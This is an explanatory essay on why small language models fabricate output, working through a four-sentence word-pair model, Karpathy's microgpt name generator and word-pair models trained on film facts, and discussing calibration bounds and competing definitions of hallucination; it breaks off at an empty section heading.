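# Hallucination in small language models trained on repetitive text

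## What counts as fabricated output, shown with a four-sentence model

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the opening words of a sentence, it computes how likely each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on very large models of this type. Language models of every size sometimes produce false sentences that read as statements of fact, which is usually called hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with some 600 billion adjustable numbers, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and requested a date only if the model had it. In three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

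Far smaller models do something that looks similar. A program with a few thousand adjustable numbers, trained on a list of first names, outputs names that are not on the list. A model trained on the same short text hundreds of times may reproduce parts of it and splice other parts together. Toy models like these are very useful for research because a person can check each output against the whole training text, which nobody can do for an assistant trained on much of the web. How much these checks teach us about assistants depends on whether a tiny overfitted model and a large assistant go wrong for the same reasons. That question is hard to state clearly without some vocabulary, and a corpus of four sentences, small enough to work through on paper, is enough to introduce most of it.

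### Counting word pairs

The whole training text is four sentences: "Ana lives in Rome", "Ben lives in Oslo", "Cleo lives in Lima", and "Dev lives in Cairo". Each person has one home, and every sentence is true.

Language models break text into tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. The eleven tokens in this corpus are its ten distinct words and a marker for the boundary between sentences. A very simple language model predicts each token from the one before it. To train it, we count how often each of the eleven tokens comes after a given token and record each count as a share of the total. The resulting 121 shares are the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, and all but 17 of them are zero.

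Each share is a next-token probability. After "Ben", the probability of "lives" is 1. After "in", each of the four cities has probability 1/4. The probability of a sentence is the product of its next-token probabilities, so "Ben lives in Rome" has probability 1/4 × 1 × 1 × 1/4 = 1/16. Four names and four cities make sixteen equally likely sentences, and twelve of them are false. The model therefore generates a fabricated sentence 75% of the time, although every sentence is grammatical and the training text contains no errors.

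When the model picks a city, the name is no longer in its context. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the same weakness with a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. It cannot reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", because "she" or "he" came too early in the sentence, and they prove that it must get at least half of such cases wrong. A trigram model would do no better than a word-pair model on Ana and the others, because the two words before the city are always "lives in". With three words of context, the name is included and the error rate drops to zero.

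Training loss measures how badly a model predicts its own training text. The standard version, cross-entropy, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. The word-pair model's loss is 2 bits on the name, 2 on the city and 0 on the rest, for a total of 4 bits per sentence. A model that can use the name to predict the city has a loss of only 2 bits per sentence, all from the name. No model can legitimately do better, because nothing in the corpus predicts which name comes next.

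### Repeating everything, or only Ana

An epoch is one full pass of training over the data. After 100 epochs, the word-pair model has counted "in" 400 times and "in Rome" 100 times, so "Rome" still follows "in" 1/4 of the time. Uniform repetition repeats every sentence equally often, so it multiplies every count by the same number. The proportions don't change, and 75% of the model's sentences are still false.

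Repeating only some sentences, however, changes the probabilities. Suppose Ana's sentence appears ten times and the other three once each. Those three are now monofacts, facts that occur exactly once in the training data. "Ana" opens a sentence with probability 10/13, and "Rome" follows "in" with probability 10/13, whoever the sentence is about. True sentences have a total probability of (10/13)² + 3 × (1/13)² = 103/169. False ones make up the remaining 66/169, or 39%.

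Despite what looks like a large improvement, the model has become worse at completing "Ben lives in". It now produces "Rome" 10 times in 13 and the correct "Oslo" only once in 13. Before the repetition, it produced "Oslo" a quarter of the time.

Two ways of measuring fabrication give different results on this corpus. Free generation has the model produce text without a prompt and counts the false sentences. Prompted recall supplies the start of a statement and checks the completion. Averaged over the four people, prompted recall is right (10 + 1 + 1 + 1)/13 ÷ 4 = 1/4 of the time, the same as before Ana's sentence was repeated. This average stays the same for any repetition counts, because the model gives the four possible completions the same probabilities for every person, and those probabilities add up to one. In free generation, the share of false sentences drops from 75% to 39% only because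 the model produces more sentences about Ana.

Temperature, a setting that a user can change after training, widens the disagreement. Sampling at temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, so a T below 1 favours tokens that were already likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds of 10 to 1 become 100 to 1, and false sentences in free generation fall to under 6%. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most likely token, so in free generation it repeats "Ana lives in Rome" forever and never makes a false statement, but it still gets three of the four names wrong when prompted with each in turn.

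A reported hallucination rate therefore means little unless we know how the researchers collected the outputs. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) used prompted recall. They gave the model a subject and a relation, and counted a completion as a hallucination if it matched nothing in the training data for that pair. They also warn that a model can hallucinate less simply by making fewer claims. Setting the temperature to 0 does this to an extreme degree in the four-sentence model.

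### A model that has the corpus by heart

If a model's predictions depend on the whole sentence so far and it fits the corpus perfectly, it gives "Oslo" a probability of 1 after "Ben lives in". It produces no false sentences in free generation and makes no mistakes in prompted recall about the four people. Kalai and colleagues mention this case as a trivial exception to their theory, since a model that reproduces random examples from an error-free corpus cannot err.

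This is memorisation, the storing of particular examples instead of a pattern that covers them. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses information theory to separate unintended memorisation, the information a model holds about one specific data set, from generalisation, the information it holds about the process that produced the data. The four sentences share the pattern "name lives in city", but who lives where has to be memorised, which takes 2 bits per person if any city could go with any name. A model's capacity is the number of such bits it can store. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) calls facts like these arbitrary, meaning that no rule lets anyone work them out without having seen them, so a model can get them right only by memorising them.

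Memorisation does not help with facts outside the corpus. If the memorising model were a strict lookup table, it would have no row for "Eve lives in" and would stop. Older word-counting systems handled such gaps by using a shorter context, here "lives in", which would give each city a probability of 1/4. A neural network needs no special rule, because it computes a probability for every token whatever the input. Only cities followed "in" during training, so cities can be expected to get nearly all of the probability. The split among them is hard to predict. It may be even, or Rome may get 97% because the numbers that represent "Eve" happen to resemble those for "Ana". Either way, the model outputs a city. It cannot abstain, which means answering "I don't know" or declining to answer, because no sentence in its training text expressed ignorance.

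Something close to the Eve case happens in a real model. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took Llama 2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on general text, and trained it further on multiple-choice questions. In one version of the training set, the answers A to D were equally common. In another, the questions on subjects unfamiliar to the model had only B or C as answers. When tested on new questions, the less familiar the question, the closer the first model's probabilities came to an even spread over the four letters, and the closer the second model's came to half B and half C. They call this default a "blind guess", which depends on the training answers and ignores the question. When they replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", that became the default. They note that networks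 without prior general training, like the one in the Eve case, fall back on a guess that reflects their training data as a whole.

### False, absent, or both

Is "Eve lives in Lima" a hallucination? The corpus does not contradict it. Eve might even live there.

Researchers do not agree on what counts as hallucination. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the word to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. In work on summaries, it came to mean any passage that the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. As models began to answer questions without a source document, the meaning shifted towards factual error. In their example, a model is given a passage containing Sherlock Holmes's address, but when asked for the address, it replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. This reply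 is a hallucination by the standard used in summarisation, but not by the one used in question answering. Liu, Gangal and colleagues argue that every definition assumes a reference world that determines what is true, and that a study should state which one it uses. Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and only false claims count as hallucinations. On their account, if the reference world is the four sentences, "Ben lives in Rome" is a hallucination and "Eve lives in Lima" is unknown.

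*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as inconsistency with the training data or the input, and treats factual error separately. If a model's training data ended in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is out of date but not a hallucination. A model that describes the stock of a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse has hallucinated, because Storyhouse does not exist and no training text described it. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) builds a test entirely from invented subjects like Storyhouse, and counts any specific answer as a hallucination and any non-committal one as a refusal.

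Researchers also disagree about whether an error must be stated confidently to count as hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve the word for errors that a model states without any sign of doubt. They reviewed papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, and 4 had done so in their own work.

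The definitions come apart on quite ordinary sentences. Suppose that Eve really does live in Lima, and that Dev has moved to Giza since the corpus was written:

| Output | False statement | No support in the training text | False and unhedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben lives in Rome | yes | yes | yes |
| Eve lives in Lima | no | yes | no |
| Dev lives in Cairo | yes | no | yes |
| I think Ben lives in Rome | yes | yes | no |

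Hron and colleagues list three ways for an output to be wrong, and the toy corpus can illustrate each. The fact may never have been in the training data (Eve, if she had lived elsewhere), it may have been there without the model memorising it (Ben), or the model may have memorised a statement that is itself wrong (Dev). It is usually impossible to tell which has happened with a large assistant, but with a toy model we can look it up.

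A suitable definition of fabrication for toy models is output that reads as a statement of fact but is false or has no basis in the training text. The definition is deliberately broad because Ben and Eve are different failures, and a study of small models should be able to report both. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which about 40% of researchers preferred the term "fabrication" to the alternatives.

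Kim and colleagues also suggest a test to distinguish errors where the model has the right information from errors where it does not. They suggest rephrasing the question or changing the settings to see whether the right answer ever appears. This test could mislead with the word-pair model, which contains nothing that links Ben to Oslo but still outputs "Oslo" a quarter of the time. Ten independent tries would produce the right answer at least once 94% of the time. Their advice to run the test at or near temperature 0 removes much of this luck, and using questions with many possible answers removes most of the rest.

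### Confidence in numbers and confidence in words

The word-pair model's ten-word vocabulary has no words for uncertainty, such as "perhaps", so it produces "Ben lives in Rome" with the same wording whether the last word had a probability of 1/4 or 10/13. Everyday talk of a model stating falsehoods "with confidence" doesn't distinguish a confident tone from a high probability. Kim and colleagues define a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty, so by their definition everything this model outputs is confident.

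Large models can hedge, but their wording is still a poor guide to whether an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with the key reference missing. The models hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, but as a way to tell the two apart, hedging scored only 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The study covers only tone because the service that ran the models didn't return token probabilities.

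In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to rate their own answers from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with the probability each model had assigned to the answer it chose. The average correlation across individual examples was very weak, at 0.135, partly because many models gave nearly every answer a high rating, which left little variation to correlate.

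Token probabilities may not show when a model is hallucinating. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 measures of uncertainty, many of them computed from token probabilities, on three older open models. Some worked well on some tasks, but the link with hallucination was often weak and changed with the task and the model. The four sentences suggest one reason. After Ana's sentence has appeared ten times, the 10/13 on "Rome" accurately records what followed "in" during training, but it doesn't measure where Ben lives.

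A model can be perfectly calibrated even when most of its output is false. Calibration means that a model's probabilities match how often things are true or occur. For example, a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. The word-pair model is perfectly calibrated about which word follows "in", yet 75% of its sentences are fabrications. Kalai and colleagues argue that training on cross-entropy loss naturally pushes models towards calibration, and that errors about arbitrary facts come with it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* derives a minimum rate for such errors, but says that hallucination is not inevitable, because later stages of training can sacrifice calibration to reduce it. The minimum depends on the share of monofacts in the training data, a prediction that researchers have tested using word-pair models trained on film facts.

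### Why repetition changes a neural network

A model that learns by counting gains nothing from repeated passes over the corpus. Current large language models are all neural networks, which learn by adjusting their parameters. These start more or less random, and each training example shifts them a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After one pass, the network's predictions are usually still far from the frequencies in the text, so further passes keep changing them.

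*Forking* (Yu, Guo et al., 2026) gives an idealised version of the step that is simple enough to work through by hand. A network computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. When training shows only one continuation after some context, each step raises that continuation's score by an amount proportional to (1 − p), where p is its current probability, and lowers every other score in proportion to that token's own probability. Take the context "Ben lives in", with the four cities equally likely at the start and the constant of proportionality set to 1. The probability of "Oslo" rises from 25% to 48% after one pass, 65% after two, 92% after ten and a little over 99% after a hundred. No step lowers it, because "Oslo" is the only city that follows those three words.

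A network that used only the previous word could not memorise the four sentences. After "in", Ana's sentence would raise the score of "Rome" and the other three would lower it. Once each of the four possible next words had a probability of 1/4, these changes would cancel out, and further passes would have no effect. Repetition leads to memorisation only where the network can distinguish the examples, and a network that uses whole sentences can do that very well.

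Overfitting means fitting the training examples so closely that performance on new examples gets worse. The usual sign is a training loss that keeps falling while the loss on held-out text rises. Suppose the held-out sentence is "Eve lives in Lima". A network that spreads its probability evenly over the four cities has a loss of 2 bits on the last word, while one that has learned to put 97% on "Rome" and 1% on each of the others has a loss of 6.6 bits.

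Yu and colleagues saw this happen abruptly in a small network with extra lookup tables that stored a separate set of numbers for each two-word and three-word combination. Training loss and held-out loss fell together during the first pass over the data. When the text repeated, a gap opened between them, and it grew by another step at each new pass. Rare combinations accounted for much of the gap, as one would expect if the cause is contexts with only one or two known continuations. In the most informative experiment, they left a random 2% of three-word contexts out of the loss from the second pass on. The gap for those contexts grew by 0.007 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 1.018 in a control run that kept them in. The same network without the tables showed only a small gap after 20 passes, and repetition even improved its predictions of continuations absent from the training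 text. Whether repetition leads to memorising therefore depends on how separately the network can treat each context.

In ordinary training, up to about four uniform passes over the same data work almost as well as fresh text, according to earlier work cited by Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that the value of repeated data falls towards zero past a few epochs, and that held-out loss rises again much later. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained for 16 epochs on worked solutions, which it memorised almost perfectly whether there were 200 or 3,200. Its held-out loss rose, as is typical of overfitting, but it did better on benchmarks than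 models trained for one epoch on more data.

Chudnovsky and colleagues tested selective repetition by keeping repeated text at 10% of training and varying its source from a large pool of documents repeated a few times to a tiny pool repeated thousands of times. Held-out loss was highest between these extremes. It peaked at about 1,400 repeats of some 50,000 tokens for a model with 34 million parameters, and at about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens for one with 344 million. At its peak loss, the larger model did only as well as one trained without repetition using two-thirds of the computation.

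However, loss is a poor measure of fabrication. When Ana's sentence appears ten times, the word-pair model's training loss falls from 4 to 2.3 bits per sentence, but its answers about the four people are wrong just as often as before.

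## A character model trained on 32,000 names

Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (February 2026) is a complete GPT, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, in 200 lines of Python that need no other software. It trains for about a minute on a laptop, using a list of 32,033 first names, and then prints twenty names. Karpathy calls it an art project. The list comes from *makemore*, his 2022 name generator, and contains the most common names in US Social Security data for 2018.

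The network's tokens are the 26 lower-case letters and a marker that stands at both ends of every name. To generate a name, the program feeds in the marker and then draws one token at a time until the marker comes up again. The word-pair model could use only the previous word, but this network has a component called attention that lets each prediction use information from every earlier letter of the name. The network has 4,192 parameters, compared with 1.6 billion in GPT-2, a predecessor of the models in ChatGPT.

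Each training step uses one name. For "emma", the network makes five predictions: "e" after the marker, "m" after "e", "m" after "em", "a" after "emm", and the marker after "emma". The program averages the cross-entropy loss over the five. It then works out whether a small increase in each of the 4,192 parameters would raise or lower that average, and adjusts them accordingly. The loss starts at 3.3 nats, equivalent to an even guess among 27 tokens. After 1,000 steps it has fallen to around 2.37, equivalent to an even guess among about 11.

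The first ten names in Karpathy's sample are "kamon", "ann", "karai", "jaire", "vialan", "karia", "yeran", "anna", "areli" and "kaina". Thirteen of the sample's 20 names begin with "k" or "a", partly because he sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which favours common first letters.

### Three per cent of the list

Microgpt's default settings rule out overfitting because training uses no entry more than once. Karpathy's code shuffles the list and takes the next entry at each step, so 1,000 steps use 1,000 entries, or 3.1% of the list. Training never uses the other 31,033. A full epoch would take about 32 times as many steps.

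The program measures the loss on a name before it adjusts the parameters to that name, and it uses each entry only once. Every printed loss therefore comes from an entry that the network has not yet trained on, so training loss and held-out loss are the same number here.

The loss could also be much lower. No model could reach zero on the whole list, which Karpathy gives as the lowest possible value, because the next name can't be predicted. A model that had memorized the list and gave each entry a probability of 1/32,033 would have a loss of 10.4 nats per name, or roughly 1.5 nats per prediction, since each name takes about seven predictions. The default network in Karpathy's makemore, with about 200,000 parameters, gets to around 1.92 on names held out of its training. Microgpt, at 2.37, has learned little beyond some spelling. It invents names without overfitting or repeated data, so invention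 doesn't require repetition, though repetition may add to fabrication in other models.

The share of new names should fall as training goes on. At the start, all 27 tokens are about equally likely, so any particular five-letter name has about a one in 27⁶ (387 million) chance of being produced. The network's output is therefore nearly all new and nearly all gibberish. As its spelling improves, more of its output matches real names, including names it has never trained on, so the share of new names falls even if it memorises nothing. Further passes over the list would then make the listed names in particular more likely, just as repetition made "Oslo" more likely after "Ben lives in". A network large enough to store the whole list would eventually produce almost only names from it.

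Microgpt is too small to memorise the list. Lowering the loss from 1.92, which good general spelling can achieve, to the memoriser's 1.5 takes about 3 nats (4.4 bits) of extra information per name. That is roughly 140,000 bits for the whole list, or more than 30 per parameter, and networks of this type store far less than that in practice. However long microgpt trained, the share of new names in its output should level off well above zero. Makemore's default network would need less than one bit per parameter, so it might well memorise the list if left to train. The code guards against this by checking the held-out loss every 500 steps and saving the network only when that loss is the lowest so far.

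### "Anna" is not a new name

The microgpt script prints its samples under a heading that describes them as "new, hallucinated names". The heading is a fixed line in Karpathy's code, and the script never compares the samples with the names in the training data.

An interactive tutorial based on microgpt went further and stated that four examples of the model's output, "kamon", "karai", "anna" and "anton", were not copied from the data set. In March 2026, a reader in the Hacker News discussion *Microgpt explained interactively* looked up the four names and found all of them in the data. "Anna" is the 54th entry in zyan1de's *makemore-names*, a public copy of the list. At least four of Karpathy's twenty samples were therefore not new, and "ann" and "lara" may well be on the list too.

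"Anna" should have given the mistake away, but most people would assume the model had invented "kamon" and "karai". Checking whether a name is new requires searching the training data, because even an odd-looking name may already be there.

Even so, the tutorial may have been partly right, because a name can be on the list without being a copy. The default run trains on only 1,000 of the 32,033 names. If the network hasn't memorized particular names, a listed name in its output has about a 1 in 32 chance of being one of those 1,000, and the chance that all four are among the other 31,033 is about 88%. The network most likely built "kamon" from general spelling patterns, and it happened to be a real name. The shuffle uses a fixed random seed, so anyone can check by printing the first 1,000 shuffled entries.

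Unlike microgpt, Karpathy's makemore sets 1,000 names aside before training and sorts its samples into those in the training set, those in the held-out set and those in neither. A sample in the held-out set is a real name that the network produced without having trained on it. The counts can also reveal memorisation. With 31,033 entries in training and 1,000 held out, a network that remembered no particular names would produce names from the two sets in a ratio of about 31 to 1. A much higher ratio would mean it was reproducing its training examples.

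### Baby names, a Yahoo link and a software licence

Karpathy made a similar check more than a decade before microgpt. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), he trained a recurrent network on 8,000 baby names and found that 90% of the names it generated were not in the training data. This older type of network reads text one character at a time and carries forward a set of numbers that summarises what came before.

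He published only the new names, among them "Levette", "Nenotto" and "Alessia". Alessia is a common name in Italy, so a name can be missing from the training data and still be real. The 90% figure is hard to compare with microgpt, where at most 16 of the 20 samples were new. The 2015 list was a quarter of the size, so a generated name was less likely to match one on the list by chance, and the essay doesn't give the temperature used for the names.

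The essay also has an early use of the word "hallucinated" for a language model's inventions. Karpathy trained a network on 96 megabytes of Wikipedia, and it generated text formatted like an encyclopedia article, with a link to a page on a Yahoo site. He pointed out that the address didn't exist and the model had "just hallucinated it". The network also made up timestamps and ID numbers inside correctly formatted page records. Harvey Mudd College's *Time to Guess! (+ Reflections on the Results)*, a page for a course on language processing, notes that his use of the word came about seven years before people widely used it for chatbots.

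An invented link is closer to a false statement than an invented name is. Readers take a link in an encyclopedia article to mean that a page exists at that address, and they can check whether it does.

In 2015, Karpathy also trained several networks with about 10 million parameters on 474 megabytes of Linux source code. When the output reached the start of a new file, it often reproduced the GNU licence notice character by character, then continued with code that used undefined variables. The notice appears at the top of a great many Linux files, while most other passages occur only once or a few times. This unplanned, selective repetition is the obvious explanation for why the output was accurate on the notice and made up elsewhere, but Karpathy didn't test whether it was the cause.

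### Is "karia" a hallucination?

Karpathy says that microgpt inventing a name like "karia" is "the same phenomenon as ChatGPT confidently stating a false ...", because a model "has no concept of truth" and only captures which sequences are plausible given its training data. According to The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy*, he had earlier described language models as "dream machines" whose output people call hallucination only when the dream goes wrong. He did grant that hallucination is a problem in an assistant.

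The code generates text in a single loop, and no line of it looks anything up, which supports his account of how the text is produced. The loop produced "Anna" and "karia" in exactly the same way, and telling them apart requires a list outside the network. ChatGPT runs the same loop, but it has far more parameters, was trained on far more data, and was then trained further on conversations and on its own scored responses.

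But "karia" isn't a statement, so it can't be false. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as "plausible but false statements", and *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026) defines them as false information that a language model outputs. By either definition, microgpt has never hallucinated. Although the tutorial's statement about the four names was false, the names themselves aren't fabrication either, in the sense of output that reads as a statement of fact.

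The comparison may hold if we read each output as a claim that the name is on the list. "Anna" is then true and "karia" false, if Karpathy is right that "karia" isn't a real name, which his script doesn't check. This reading helps his argument because whether a name is on the list is to some extent an arbitrary fact, like Adam Kalai's birthday. The reader on Hacker News found "karai" in the data, which differs from "karia" only in the order of the last two letters. No spelling rule determines which of the two American parents chose in 2018, so a network that hasn't memorised which is on the list can easily produce either.

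On this reading, microgpt makes an error only when it produces a new name, but producing new names is its purpose. A model that had memorised the whole list would make no errors and would be useless as a name generator, whereas an assistant that had memorised everyone's birthday would be better at answering questions about birthdays. Parents could also make Karia a real name by giving it to a baby, but nobody can make 3 July the correct date for Kalai's birthday.

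When microgpt generates names freely, it also can't make the kind of error ChatGPT makes when it gives a false birthday. ChatGPT's answer is wrong for the person named in the prompt. Microgpt starts from a marker that thousands of names could acceptably follow, whereas "Ben lives in" has one correct completion.

A list of names contains no true statements to learn from, so microgpt would lack a "concept of truth" even if its loop could produce one in a larger model.

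Karpathy's comparison therefore correctly describes how the text is generated, but it doesn't explain why an assistant gets some facts right and others wrong. To study that, researchers need a toy model that can generate false statements, such as a word-pair model trained on facts about films.

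## Word-pair models trained on film facts with controlled repetition

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained word-pair models on statements about films and controlled how often each statement appeared, to test a theorem that links how often a language model states falsehoods to how many of its training facts appear only once. The link comes from an old method for estimating how much a sample has missed.

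### Ten draws and the next one

Suppose we draw ten statements at random from a very large collection of true statements about films. One statement comes up four times, another comes up twice, and four more come up once each. To estimate the chance that the eleventh draw will be a statement we haven't seen, we divide the number of statements seen exactly once by the number of draws, which gives 4/10, or 40%. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's.

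This works because four of the ten draws produced a statement that appears in none of the other nine, and there is no reason to expect the eleventh draw to be very different. The other six draws each produced one of the two repeated statements, so each has a match among the rest.

This is an estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of everything the sample left out. Its error shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n draws, so it is very rough for ten draws and good for a million. The four statements that came up once are called monofacts, and their share of all the draws is the monofact rate.

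### Why a calibrated model must fabricate

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala turned this estimate into a lower bound on fabrication. They assume ideal conditions, in which the training text has no errors, each document contains at most one fact, and the model generates text without a prompt. The facts are arbitrary, so knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the others.

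In the film example, about 40% of new text would consist of statements outside the sample, so a calibrated model has to put about 40% of its probability on statements it has never seen. Nothing in the training text shows which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that 40% goes to false statements.

The simplest version of the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

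hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The third term is tiny for most kinds of fact, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. To measure miscalibration, Kalai and Vempala group statements by the probability the model gives them. They compare each group's total probability under the model with its true total, add up the absolute differences and halve the sum. This measures calibration on whole statements. Next-word calibration isn't enough for their purposes, because old trigram models had it and mostly produced gibberish.

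The bound gives different minimum hallucination rates for different kinds of fact. If half of all posts about what somebody had for lunch appear only once, a calibrated model should fabricate about half of the lunches it describes. The minimum should be much lower for references to research papers, since authors list their papers on websites and CVs, and other papers cite them. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity may be the reason.

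They also show that no one can prove a much higher minimum for the hallucination rate. For example, a model could divide 60% of its probability equally among the six film statements it has seen and spread the other 40% evenly over every statement it hasn't. Its hallucination rate couldn't exceed the monofact rate, and with a large enough sample it would be almost perfectly calibrated. This kind of calibration is quite a weak requirement, since the model gives the statement that came up four times the same 10% as each of the other five.

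### Adding prompts and "I don't know"

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the bound to models that answer questions and can decline to answer. They start with a test of whether a model can tell valid statements from random errors, mixed in equal parts. A statement counts as labelled valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. They prove that a model's error rate when generating text is at least twice its error rate on this test, minus the ratio of valid statements to errors and minus a term δ. This term is the gap between the probability that the model gives to all statements above the threshold and their real probability.

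The factor of two arises because an error that the model wrongly places above the threshold makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/E. For valid statements that fall below the threshold, the argument is the same as in the film example. If δ is small, the model must give statements below the threshold about as much total probability as they have in real text, and the few valid ones among them can't account for much of it.

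They then apply this to arbitrary facts. Each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set, and the training text sometimes gives the answer and sometimes says "I don't know". The singleton rate is the number of prompts that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples N. With a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

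For birthdays the second term is only 2/364, or about 0.5%. The bound shows that training text with no errors and plenty of abstentions isn't enough to stop a model from fabricating, though Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that one might expect it to be. A calibrated model abstains about as often as its training text does, which may be much less often than the model lacks the answer.

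The third term matters a great deal for toy models:

| Training examples | 7/√n (original bound) | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N (with prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 1.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| 1 million | 0.007 | 0.12 |
| 100 million | 0.0007 | 0.015 |

If a toy model trains on 10,000 birthdays that each appear only once, the theorem guarantees only that its error rate is at least about 9%, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Below roughly 7,900 examples, the correction is larger than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The guarantee is weak at these sizes because the proof needs a large sample to rule out chance and uses cautious constants, not because small models fabricate less. A toy experiment with prompts would need hundreds of thousands of examples to confirm or refute this theorem. The original bound is much more useful at toy sizes, and Miao and Kearns tested that one.

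### How a reciting model escapes the bound

A model that recites random examples from an error-free training text makes no errors, but the bound still holds because δ is large. In the film example, this model gives the six statements it has seen a total probability of 100%, while their real total is about 60%. Subtracting this gap of 40 points from the monofact rate of 40% gives a minimum error rate of zero.

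A model that always says "I don't know" also has a minimum of zero, for the same reason. If the training text answers 90% of prompts, this model abstains on every prompt when it should abstain on only 10%, so δ is 0.9. At most about 90% of the training examples can be singletons, which is too few to raise the minimum above zero.

Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training rules out such models by driving δ towards zero. If δ isn't zero, the loss can be lowered by multiplying every probability above the threshold by some constant and then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to one. A model that has reached the lowest loss available to it can't be improved this way.

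However, the loss in this argument is the expected loss on fresh text. The reciting model has the lowest possible loss on its training text but infinite loss on fresh text, because it gives zero probability to 40% of that text. When a large network trains on the same small data set for many epochs, its training loss can keep falling as the network moves towards reciting the data. An overfitted toy model can therefore fabricate less in free generation than the monofact rate suggests. Miao and Kearns describe miscalibration as a measure of overfitting, which is about right in this setting.

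### When the model is too weak

Some errors are unrelated to monofacts. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, for questions with one right answer and C options, the error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest error rate that any model of the given type can reach on the validity test. This bound has no calibration term.

Their trigram example has two options, "her mind" and "his mind". The model gives "her mind" the same probability whether the sentence began with "She" or "He", so any threshold labels it the same way in both sentences and is wrong in one of them. The lowest possible error rate on the test is therefore 1/2, and the bound gives 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2. Repeating both sentences a million times each in the training text wouldn't change this. Making one of them more common wouldn't help either, as long as the two prompts were equally common in use.

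Kalai and colleagues now similarly attribute invented references to neural networks storing titles less reliably than databases do. The monofact argument doesn't predict such references, since few published papers should appear only once in the training data.

### Twenty thousand film statements

Miao and Kearns took 20,000 true statements from the film database IMDb. Each statement lists an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, for example "Timothée Chalamet, Zendaya, Dune: Part Two, Denis Villeneuve, Science Fiction, 2024". They left out filler words, which would have put a word-pair model at a disadvantage. The model treats each of the six parts as one word. It draws the first actor, then draws each later part using only the one before it.

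To control repetition, Miao and Kearns gave each statement a number of copies drawn from a Pareto distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large. They then drew the training sample at random from all the copies. A shape parameter, γ, sets how unequal the numbers of copies are. When γ is low, a few statements dominate and monofacts are rare. After training, the model generated as many statements as it had trained on, and any that weren't among the original 20,000 counted as hallucinations.

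In the February 2025 preprint, which used training samples of 5,000, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to 45% as the monofact rate rose from 0 to 80%. In the *PNAS* version, published in February 2026 and based on samples of 10,000, it rose from about 0 to 50% as the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%. The relationship was nearly linear, with the hallucination rate rising about half a percentage point for each percentage point increase in the monofact rate.

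A hallucination rate of 45% is well below a monofact rate of 80%. For the original bound to hold, the model must have been miscalibrated by at least about 25 percentage points, after allowing 10 for the size of the sample. Miao and Kearns found that, before they repeated any training data, miscalibration was higher when monofacts were more common. This makes sense for a word-pair model trained on films, because many actors and titles appear only once in the sample. Each of these has only one possible continuation, so the model copies its training text for much of a statement.

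The last step should be the hardest, because the model must choose a year after seeing only the genre. A statement with the wrong year is false, so a hallucination rate of 45% means that at least 55% of the years were right, which is surprisingly high. Either the genre labels were very specific or the films came from only a few years. Miao and Kearns also tried models with more words of context, which hallucinated less but followed the same pattern.

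### Are monofacts the cause?

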